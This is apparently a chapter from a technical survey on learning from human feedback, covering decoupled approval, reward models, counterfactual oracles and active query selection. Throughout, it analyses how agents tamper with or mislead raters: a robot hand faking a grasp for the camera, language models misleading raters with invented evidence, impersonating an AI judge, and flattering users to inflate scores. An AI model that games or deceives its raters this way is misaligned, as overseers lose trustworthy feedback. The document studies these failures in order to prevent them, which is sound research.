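### Traces bring back a discount factor

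Trainers in both methods score what the agent has just done, so neither method is decoupled. This could lead to tampering, but the experiments could not have shown it because the agents had no way to reach the trainer's controls.

Crediting several actions also weakens the protection that myopic optimisation gives. Write $g_t$ for the policy gradient of the action at step $t$, $f_t$ for the feedback at that step and $\lambda$ for the fading factor. If a trace runs without a cut-off, the total update is proportional to

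$$\sum_t f_t \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k g_{t-k} = \sum_j g_j \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k f_{j+k}.$$

The right-hand side groups the same terms by action. Each action gets credit for its own feedback plus a discounted sum of all later feedback, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of $\lambda$. An agent trained this way can gain by preparing to tamper later.

The size of the effect depends on the fading factor. Deep COACH's value of 0.35 and its cut-offs give little credit to preparatory actions. But for their wheeled robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.9999 for strong praise, so that a trainer could reward a whole sequence of behaviour at once. The robot acted about 30 times a second, so an action taken a minute before the praise still received 83% of the credit. Deep TAMER has a similar weakness over a shorter period, because an action can share the credit for any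 signal that arrives in the next four seconds.

### What decoupling would change

A decoupled version of either method could keep the encoder unchanged. The encoder learns without feedback, so corrupted feedback cannot affect it, and the proof for DA-PG covers any policy with adjustable weights, even if most of its weights are frozen. The encoder may still miss a small object that matters to the task, but this would make the agent less capable without giving it an incentive to tamper with the feedback.

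Traces would no longer help. Asking about an action does not change what happens next, so later scores contain no information about earlier queries, and crediting those queries would only add noise. Each score would teach the agent about one action in one state, whereas Deep TAMER applies a signal to about 76 steps. The loss is smaller than this comparison suggests, because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical.

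The agents would also have to choose their queries differently from their actions. Both agents always take the action they currently rate highest. Arumugam and colleagues chose this rule because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that varied its actions at random. If the agents chose their queries the same way, they would always ask about the action they were taking, and decoupling would have no effect.

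However, only the queried action has to be random. The proof for DA-PG still holds if the agent always takes its top-rated action, and doing so would even reduce the noise. In a deterministic environment, the same action from the same state always leads to the same corruption, so every query in that state has the same amount added to its score until the agent's top-rated action changes. An ordinary baseline can learn that amount and subtract it.

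Deep TAMER fits its predictions to a buffer of scores from many stages of training, so decoupled queries drawn from a changing policy would be subject to the confounding described earlier. DA-QL's correction would work here too.

With only three or four actions, a simpler remedy is to ask the trainer about each action equally often throughout training. In the two-action example, this would restore the true gap, as the correction does. It would also protect against the trainer's standards rising during the session, as long as the rise lowers every score by the same amount. With hundreds of possible actions, though, the trainer would spend most of the time judging actions the agent would never take.

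Deep COACH already applies importance weights to its stored actions, which is the right kind of correction. If queries were drawn at random, these weights would make the corruption cancel on average. But they would not update the scores, so praise for an action that was once an improvement would stay in the buffer after the trainer had stopped approving of it.

The trainers' job would change most. In Bowling they gave about one signal a second and could wait to see the pins fall. To answer a decoupled query, they would have to predict where the ball would go if the agent spun it upwards now, while watching the agent do something else. If each answer took 12 seconds, 1,000 answers would take three hours and 20 minutes and cost about $67 at $20 an hour. That is affordable for one small game, but the agent would have to pause for each answer or the trainer would have to work from recordings.

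## Comparisons and reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict raters' judgements. The agent learns from the model's predictions at every step instead of waiting for raters, who judge short recorded clips covering less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Paul Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents three years earlier, but the 2017 method gives up much of what made them resistant to tampering. AI companies now use versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models.

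### Fitting a model to people's choices

Three processes run in parallel. The agent acts and updates its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. A program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on the rater's answers.

The model gives each step a predicted reward $\hat r(o,a)$, which depends on what the agent observed and what it did. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the totals over the two clips. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is

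$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

Suppose the totals are 1.5 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second. The predicted probability that the rater picks the first clip is then $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Training widens the gap between the totals slightly if the rater picks the first clip, and narrows it with a correction nearly three times as large if the rater picks the second. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71% and limits the effect of a careless click.

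Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so people's choices cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. The researchers therefore rescaled the predictions to a fixed average and spread.

Contractors received one or two sentences about each task and an instruction to judge only what they saw in the clip. This is easier than giving approval, because they don't have to predict what an action will lead to. The learning algorithm does that instead, with a discount factor of 0.99 in the Atari games and 0.995 in the robot tasks.

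Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In tests with a simulated rater, comparisons also worked much better than exact scores on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on Atari. The reward model learned more per question from clips than from single frames. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers used the shortest length at which this was no longer the case.

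### One comparison for 9,000 steps

A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment with real raters needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, they performed slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes before success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful because raters were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

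Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. Agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and Space Invaders they improved a great deal but never caught up, even with 5,500 comparisons. Agents trained on 5,500 comparisons per game from human raters usually did as well as agents trained on simulated feedback, or slightly worse. In Qbert the human-trained agent never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it outperformed an agent trained on the game's own points, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

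The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which one researcher made in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, but it produced a less elegant flip.

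These savings are possible because the reward model can score a step without asking a rater, whereas DA-PG, the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval, needs a new answer from the rater at every step. An Atari agent trained with a reward model ran for 50 million steps on 5,500 comparisons, or one for about every 9,000 steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so raters saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. If the same ratio had been enough in the 3D world, 100 million steps would have needed about 11,000 comparisons. At four seconds each, that is about 12 hours of rating instead of 111,000. This is only a rough estimate because the tasks differ.

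Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the feedback further would bring diminishing returns. This conclusion holds when anyone can do the work after playing the game for five minutes, but not when the judgements require paying an expert.

### Why the questions have to continue

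In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations unlike those in the clips people had compared. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. People would have marked this behavior down if they had still been giving feedback.

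*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the answers it learned from and still fail when an agent is trained on it, because optimisation concentrates on behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. For example, suppose an agent chooses among 100 equally good actions, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The action with the highest predicted reward is then overrated by about 2.5 points on average, and by more if the agent chooses among more actions.

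New comparisons correct the reward model where the agent has begun to exploit it, so Christiano and colleagues collected them throughout training. For Atari, they collected 500 comparisons from an untrained agent and then gradually reduced the rate, which fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames. They trained the model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that old clips would not outweigh new ones. The number of comparisons still depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes, but no longer directly on the number of steps.

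*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how much fresh feedback helps when training language models. It ran four rounds of training, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. A large reward model replaced the human raters, so the researchers could measure the score that the smaller, trained reward model was supposed to predict. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point had large-model scores below zero, while policies from the fourth round stayed above zero. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation of the trained reward model remained after the fourth.

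The best results came from keeping all the comparisons and restarting the policy from its original weights each round. When training continued from a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model, the new policy often failed to recover, even with an improved reward model. Computing time can therefore replace some human time, since restarting a policy requires no new human comparisons.

Language models still exploit reward models in 2026. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper addresses this by giving the reward model information about the language model's internal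 state, so that the reward model can adapt as the language model changes.

### Behaviour that only looks good

The errors in Pong and the apologies came from the reward model. Raters make errors too, and the 2017 method gives an agent an incentive to cause them. The method is not myopic, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a predicted reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. The agent can therefore gain by preparing to mislead a rater later. The method is also not decoupled, because raters judge clips of what the agent has just done.

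Comparisons protect against rater bias that affects both clips equally. A generous mood that makes both look better by the same amount doesn't change which one the rater chooses. Anything that makes one clip look better than it should can still distort the choice.

OpenAI described such a case when it announced the method. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, which solved this particular problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* uses the example to illustrate what can happen when raters see only part of a scene.

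A reward model can make such a mistake worse. Once raters prefer a few clips of the false grasp, the model predicts high reward for similar behaviour in thousands of steps that nobody will watch.

Drawing the queried behaviour independently would not help if the rater judged it from a video with the same camera angle. The false grasp raises the score only for queries about itself, so it is a self-aggrandizing action, which the proof for decoupled approval does not cover. A rater who read the proposal "hold the hand between the camera and the object" would reject it. But this would require actions large enough to describe in words, because the rater would learn little from a list of joint movements. In a later method, people judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts.

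### Convincing raters of wrong answers

Language models can produce a similar illusion with words. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers. They gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. The raters could consult the story and earned twice as much for a correct verdict.

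Training a language model with a general reward model, built from public votes on chatbot answers, raised raters' approval of its answers by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. When the model was wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. With a reward model built for this task, acceptance of such wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models picked out favourable evidence or invented it. In a programming experiment, in which students had ten minutes to check each program, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

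Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, found serious problems in the training set-up. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could not check an answer against the text. The language model saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 88% of cases was not enough to answer the question. It could therefore seldom find the right answer, and doing so would have increased its reward little.

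They reran the experiment with the general reward model. This time both models saw the full story, and the language model was newer and reasoned before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as the predicted reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

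In a reply published with the critique, researchers from the original team say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward models to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. The human results therefore show that a model trained on uninformed verdicts can mislead people, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens when raters and models have the information they need. They do suggest a risk in saving rater time by letting people judge without checking.

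A more recent experiment avoids these problems but uses no human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the full solution, and the researchers measured accuracy by checking the final answers against the correct ones. The judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

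Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept accuracy near a peak of about 75%, compared with 77% for training on the correct answers. The critic, which shared the trained model's weights, was meant to help the judge. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, it soon won nearly every case by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments.

### Scoring two actions and subtracting

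If a change in the rater's mood shifts the ratings of two options equally, it cancels out when they are compared, and decoupled approval can use the same effect. Uesato and colleagues did not derive the following result, but it follows from their assumptions.

At each step the learner draws three actions independently from its policy. It takes $a$ and asks the rater to score both $k_1$ and $k_2$. The two scores reach the learner in the same next state $s'$, so query-independent corruption adds the same $c_{s'}$ to each:

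$$\tilde d_1 - \tilde d_2 = \big(\delta(s,k_1) + c_{s'}\big) - \big(\delta(s,k_2) + c_{s'}\big) = \delta(s,k_1) - \delta(s,k_2).$$

The corruption is gone from every single difference. Write $g_i$ for the policy gradient of a queried action, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k_i \mid s)$. The learner can then use the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(\tilde d_1 - \tilde d_2)(g_1 - g_2).$$

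Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them multiply one action's score by the other action's gradient, and these average to zero because the actions are independent and the average gradient is zero. The other two each average to $\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$, so the average update is the same as in DA-PG.

The rater could instead give one signed number for how much better the first action is than the second. Whether this works as well depends on where the corruption occurs. A flattered user who thinks better of both actions still reports the true difference. But if tampering changes the number after the rater has given it, as pushing a block does in the 3D world, the whole offset remains because only one number passes through the corrupted channel.

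As before, let the user's true scores be 8 for the reminder and 3 for the flattering message. Suppose that sending the flattering message also interferes with the app that records the answers, adding 6 to every number. The assistant takes each action half the time, and a single weight controls the balance between them. The table covers queries about two different actions. A positive push makes the reminder more likely.

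| Taken action | First queried action | Two scores, subtracted | Push | One signed comparison | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Reminder | 8 − 3 = 5 | +2.5 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Reminder | Flattery | 3 − 8 = −5 | +2.5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Flattery | Reminder | 14 − 9 = 5 | +2.5 | 11 | +5.5 |
| Flattery | Flattery | 9 − 14 = −5 | +2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both methods push by 2.5 on average, but the signed comparison does so only because each action comes first equally often. If the app always listed flattery first, the average push would fall to 1, and with an offset above 10 it would turn negative, so the assistant would learn to flatter. Keeping only the sign of the answer also loses information. In the last two rows both answers are positive, so their signs don't show which action the user prefers.

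### What pairing saves

In the earlier two-action example, an agent that tampered on 5% of steps and gained 10 points each time needed 46 scores per action if the rater's scores varied by 1 point. Scoring in pairs removes the noise from tampering, which reduces the number to 8. If the rater's scores vary by 2 points, pairing reduces the number from 70 to 32.

Pairs would also make old answers easier to reuse. Taking the difference between the two scores in each pair removes the corruption, so pooling answers from many stages of training would not cause the confounding described earlier. A rise in the rater's standards between sessions also cancels out if it lowers both scores equally.

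This makes it possible to train a reward model for approval on paired differences collected throughout training. The agent would learn from the model's predictions, with the discount factor still at zero. It could exploit the model's errors, but would gain nothing by preparing to exploit them later. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested such a system.

The mathematics is already used for other purposes. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) describes an update for language models that uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the update. Standard proximal policy optimisation, the method DA-PG builds on, lacks this property. *Poolwise* (2026) proves a similar result for training reward models. A model trained on pairwise choices is unaffected by any shift shared by all responses to a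 prompt, while a model trained to reproduce ratings also learns the shift. Both results concern ordinary responses rather than a separately drawn action, so neither tests decoupled approval.

With paired scores, the proof no longer requires the taken action to be independent of the queries. The agent could take $k_1$, so the rater would have to imagine the result of only one action. But a rater who sees the result may overrate the action that produced it, as with the task falsely marked as done, and subtracting the scores would not remove that error. Drawing the taken action independently still gives some protection against this, as long as the agent rarely tampers.

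Comparing actions in pairs does not stop the judge from being swayed by arguments within the actions. Kenton and colleagues tried showing their AI judge two solutions at once, hoping that a correct solution would make the other's flaws easier to see. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge that saw only one solution, because the preferences of the judge that saw two depended on things other than correctness.

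The paired update also lets the agent skip the question when both draws produce the same action, because $g_1 - g_2$ is then zero and the answer cannot affect learning. The agent in the earlier example, which takes one action 97% of the time, would need to ask on only about 6% of steps. Over 100 million steps, that is still about 6 million pairs.

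## Asking only some of the time

An agent can get below the 6 million pairs that the paired update still needs only by skipping some questions it would have learned from. It can skip questions at random or try to ask the ones it would learn the most from.

### Learning only from answers nobody reads

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system whose only action is to answer questions. Its answers can still influence the world. For example, a forecast that a company will do well may attract investors and so come true. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

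Usually the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone. A program then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Write $F$ for the true value, $o$ for the answer, and $I_E$ for a number that is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. With squared error as the penalty, the expected reward is

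$$\mathbb{E}\big[-I_E\,(F-o)^2\big] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\big].$$

This is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. Rarer erasure slows learning but does not change which answer is best.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A company earned a fixed base profit if its forecast stayed hidden. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of the base plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a base of 6 and a forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network learned to forecast the base profits, and its public forecasts remained wrong, as the design intends. A network rewarded for its public forecasts could have settled on 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that number makes it true ($0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$).

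Hiding an answer separates it from its effects more completely than decoupled approval does, because an answer nobody reads cannot influence anyone. But people lose the erased answers. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

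The counterfactual oracle needs no human raters, but it can learn only from questions that a program can score afterwards, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that program. An approval-based assistant does not meet the first condition, because a person has to consider an action to score it.

### Checking one step in a hundred

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano suggested consulting a person on a small random share of a system's decisions, such as 0.001%. The rest of the time, the system predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. One person could then oversee many machines, and could spend hours on a judgement even when the machine has to act within a second.

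Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the random choice of which decisions to check should come after the system has decided, and that the system must be unable to predict it. The checked decisions are then a fair sample of all decisions. If the system could tell in advance which decisions someone would check, it might learn to behave well only on those.

Random checking is easy to add to DA-PG. At each step the learner queries the rater with probability 1% and otherwise leaves the weights unchanged. The average update keeps its direction but is one hundredth as large. Corruption still cancels, because whether the learner queries is independent of both the taken action and the queried action. But random checking gives no protection by itself. An ordinary approval learner that queries the rater on 1% of steps still drifts towards flattery, only a hundred times more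 slowly.

The agent also learns a hundred times more slowly per step. In the two-action example with an offset of 10, the learner needed about 400 scores to settle the choice, so it now needs about 40,000 steps. The table shows the same calculation for the 3D world, where each score takes four seconds.

| | Ask at every step | Ask on 1% of steps, same run | Ask on 1% of steps, same number of scores |
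|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Scores | 100 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| Rating time | 111,000 hours | 1,100 hours | 111,000 hours |
| Running time | 8 hours | 8 hours | 33 days |

If the agent needs 100 million scores, random checking just spreads the same rating work over a longer run. It saves work only when successive states are alike enough for one judgement to cover several of them. Suppose an agent acts 20 times a second and each situation lasts five seconds. A rater who answers at every step judges nearly the same scene 100 times. With 1% checks, the rater gets one question per situation on average, and 63% of situations get at least one. Deep TAMER's trainers did something similar when they gave a signal about every 25 steps.

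Under decoupling, extra scores help average out the noise from tampering, even in a scene that hardly changes. Skipping scores at random doesn't reduce the number needed for this.

Rare checks also make it practical to score an action before the agent takes it, so that the action cannot affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues ruled this out because of the waiting. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, a run of 100 million steps has about 1,000 checks, and waiting four seconds for each would add just over an hour. However, 1,000 judgements are enough only if the agent can predict the other answers well. Christiano thought that a sophisticated system could do this using what else it knows about people, while a weak one might have to consult its overseer regularly.

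### Uncertainty sampling

*Active learning* means letting the learner choose which examples people label. Its simplest form, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the examples whose labels the learner is least able to predict. If a reward model gives each of two clips a 50% chance of being preferred, the rater's answer provides one bit of information. If it gives one clip a 95% chance, the expected information falls to 0.29 bits, but the comparison takes the rater just as long.

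A prediction of 50% can also mean that the rater has no preference, so asking again would add no information. Researchers therefore often train several reward models on the same answers from raters and ask about cases where the models disagree. If all the models predict 50%, more answers are unlikely to help, but if one predicts 90% and another 10%, at least one of them is wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists other criteria, such as choosing the example that would change the model most, and applies active learning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

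Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved how few questions such a method can need. Their agent first explores without any reward, guided by a bonus for unfamiliar states and actions. A program then selects state–action pairs from the recorded experience, each time taking the pair on which the remaining plausible reward functions differ most. A person labels each selected pair good or bad, and the agent plans with the reward function that it infers from the labels. The number of questions is at most of order

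$$\frac{H \, \dim^2}{\Delta^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\dim$ measures the complexity of the reward function, and each answer is right with probability greater than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. A rater who is right 80% of the time has a $\Delta$ of 0.3. At 55%, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the bound is 36 times higher.

The bound does not depend on how close to optimal the final policy must be. Once the agent has enough answers to classify every recorded pair correctly, a better policy requires only more exploration, which takes no human time. In a small simulation, the agent needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it chose questions at random.

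Approval-based learning might benefit less from asking only some of the time. Kong and Yang ask about immediate rewards, and they need less feedback partly because rewards are usually simpler than the environment. Approval already reflects an action's consequences, so the function the learner has to infer may be nearly as complex as the environment.

In other theoretical work, Wu and Sun ask a person to compare two recorded behaviours only if two reward models, drawn at random from those consistent with past answers, would disagree enough on average about the pair. They proved that this gives a nearly optimal trade-off between the number of questions and the performance lost while learning. They also recommend comparing the current policy's behaviour with an older policy's, since two runs of a nearly settled policy look much the same. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026)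 gives a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is.

### Questions that improve the wrong thing

In practice, choosing questions by disagreement often does little better than choosing them at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a difference between what improves the reward model and what improves the agent. In one experiment, an agent was trained to cross a square to a goal, and most of the clips the disagreement method selected showed places that the agent no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model across the whole square, but they gave little guidance about the agent's current behavior.

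Their remedy was to choose clips at random from the agent's latest behaviour, usually the ten most recent episodes, and to train the agent more often on that behaviour. With the same number of questions, the method beat two leading methods on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, and it also did well on three robot-arm tasks. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the agent's whole history instead. A program with access to the true rewards answered all the questions, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to the selected clips.

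DA-PG's queries already come from the agent's current behaviour, but it could also choose among them. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a program that did this for an agent that also received ordinary rewards. After each episode, the program estimated how uncertain the agent was that each action it had taken was the best one available, and asked raters about the actions with the most uncertainty. This is close to approval learning, since the raters judged single actions in particular states.

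Four simulated raters answered correctly 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the program estimated each rater's reliability from their answers. A rater who is right only 30% of the time is useful once the learner knows to reverse their answers, because the reversed answers are right 70% of the time. By the formula used earlier for disagreement between raters, each reversed answer carries about 0.12 bits of information, four times as much as an answer from the rater who is right 60% of the time.

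The benefit of choosing which questions to ask depended on the task. The table shows the area under the learning curve for three small games, where a larger area means faster learning. For a simulated diabetes patient, it shows the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
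| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Frozen Lake, most constrained map | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Blood glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

In Taxi many routes succeed, so an agent can be unsure between two equally good actions, and asking about them is a waste. On the constrained map the agent has to pass through particular gaps, and a mistake there makes the whole episode fail. Erskine and colleagues suggest that this is why selecting when to ask helped more on that map. Asking at random was enough to produce most of the gain over no feedback.

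### Language models with fewer labels

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, roughly halved the number of labels used to train a language model. Their dataset had about 62,000 pairs of answers, each already labeled with a preference. When the model strongly preferred one answer in a pair, they trained it on its own prediction. Otherwise they used the dataset's label and counted that as a query.

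| Method | Labels used | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| Standard method, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Standard method, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selected labels plus the model's own | 32,000 | 59.01 |

The saving is less impressive than it sounds, because the standard method did almost as well with 35,700 labels as with all of them. The new method's higher average came largely from a test of truthfulness, and it scored lower than the standard method on mathematics and general knowledge. The predicted labels mattered at least as much as the choice of questions, since the average fell to about 58.5 when Ji and colleagues dropped the pairs the model was confident about instead of labelling them with its predictions.

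The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters and matched the result of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. They say earlier work of this kind had reported savings of two to five times. Their reward model has several output layers whose disagreement measures its uncertainty, which the method uses to choose which answers to compare. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. It also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which keeps performance from collapsing as it did in earlier methods of this type.

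The tenfold saving is for the whole method, measured against one that collects all its comparisons from the untrained model. Part of the gain therefore comes from asking about the model's current answers, as Hu and colleagues would predict, and not from measuring uncertainty. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, replaced the human raters and also judged the final results. If the language model learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its measured performance would have improved anyway.

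The most uncertain comparison is not always the most useful one to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 language models to each prompt and tried several ways of choosing two for an AI judge to compare. One method picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. Two new methods picked pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other, given the uncertainty in the predictions. The new methods gave better results overall and matched or beat earlier datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. A comparison between a good answer and a bad one may be easy to predict, but it gives the model a clear example of what to imitate and what to avoid.

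### When selection keeps incentives aligned

These results all assume that the agent cannot influence the feedback. Kong and Yang allow wrong answers, but only random errors that don't depend on the agent's actions. Erskine and colleagues include a rater who is usually wrong, but the agent cannot make a rater wrong. Ji and colleagues mention the nearest exception, a line of work that uses a similar uncertainty test in simple decision problems with corrupted rewards. Such guarantees generally weaken as the total corruption grows, so they offer little protection against an agent that can tamper at every step. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested active selection together with decoupled approval.

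Uesato and colleagues' proof can be extended to show which ways of choosing questions are safe. Suppose that in state $s$ the chance of asking is a product $u(s,k)\,v(s,a,s')$. The factor $u$ depends only on the queried action, and $v$ only on the taken action and its result. Let $I$ be 1 if the learner asks and 0 if it does not, and write $g_k$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$. The learner divides each update by $u(s,k)$, which is an importance-sampling correction like the one in DA-QL. With query-independent corruption, the average update in that state is proportional to

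$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{I}{u(s,k)}\,\tilde d\,g_k\Big]
&= \mathbb{E}\big[v(s,a,s')\,\big(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}\big)\,g_k\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[v]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,g_k] + \mathbb{E}[v\,c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[g_k] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[v]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,g_k].
\end{aligned}$$

The proof follows the same steps as the original, and the result is the DA-PG update multiplied by a nonnegative number. The learner may therefore ask more often about actions it is unsure of, if it makes the correction. It may also ask less often, without correction, when the action taken seems to have disturbed the rater. The chance of asking must not depend on the particular combination of the action asked about and the action taken.

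The assistant example shows the difference. As before, the true scores are 8 for the reminder and 3 for flattery, 6 points are added after flattery, and the assistant takes each action half the time. The last three columns give the chance of asking under three selection rules.

| Taken action | Queried action | Push towards the reminder, if asked | By queried action | By result | By match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
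| Reminder | Reminder | +4 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Reminder | Flattery | −1.5 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Flattery | Reminder | +7 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Flattery | Flattery | −4.5 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Average push per step | | | +1.25 (corrected) | +0.69 | −0.06 |

Choosing when to ask based on the queried action gives the same average push as asking every time. Without the correction, the average would be −0.95, because the assistant asks about flattery five times as often and all the scores are positive. Choosing based on the result slows learning but keeps its direction. It also avoids most of the inflated scores, which makes the rest less noisy. But if the assistant always flattered in some state and the learner never asked for feedback after flattery, the learner would learn nothing in that state.

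Choosing by match, or asking mostly about the action the agent has just taken, breaks the rule. A developer could easily adopt it to save money, because a rater can score an action more quickly after watching its result. Most questions about flattery then go to a flattered user, and most questions about the reminder go to an unaffected one. The average score is 8.7 for flattery and 8.3 for the reminder, so the assistant learns to flatter. The usual correction does not help, because the assistant asks about each action equally often overall.

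Dividing each push by the chance of asking about that combination of taken and queried actions would restore the average push of +1.25. But the rare questions would then count 20 times as much, and a single score of 14 would produce a push of 140. The division is also impossible if any combination has no chance of being asked about.

Discarding answers can do the same harm as not asking for them. Suppose a developer discards any score above 10, the top of the scale, as an obvious sign of tampering. The only such score is the 14 that a flattered user gives the reminder. Without it, the average push is −0.5 per step, which is worse than the −0.25 of ordinary approval learning, because the 14 was cancelling another corrupted score that the filter does not catch.

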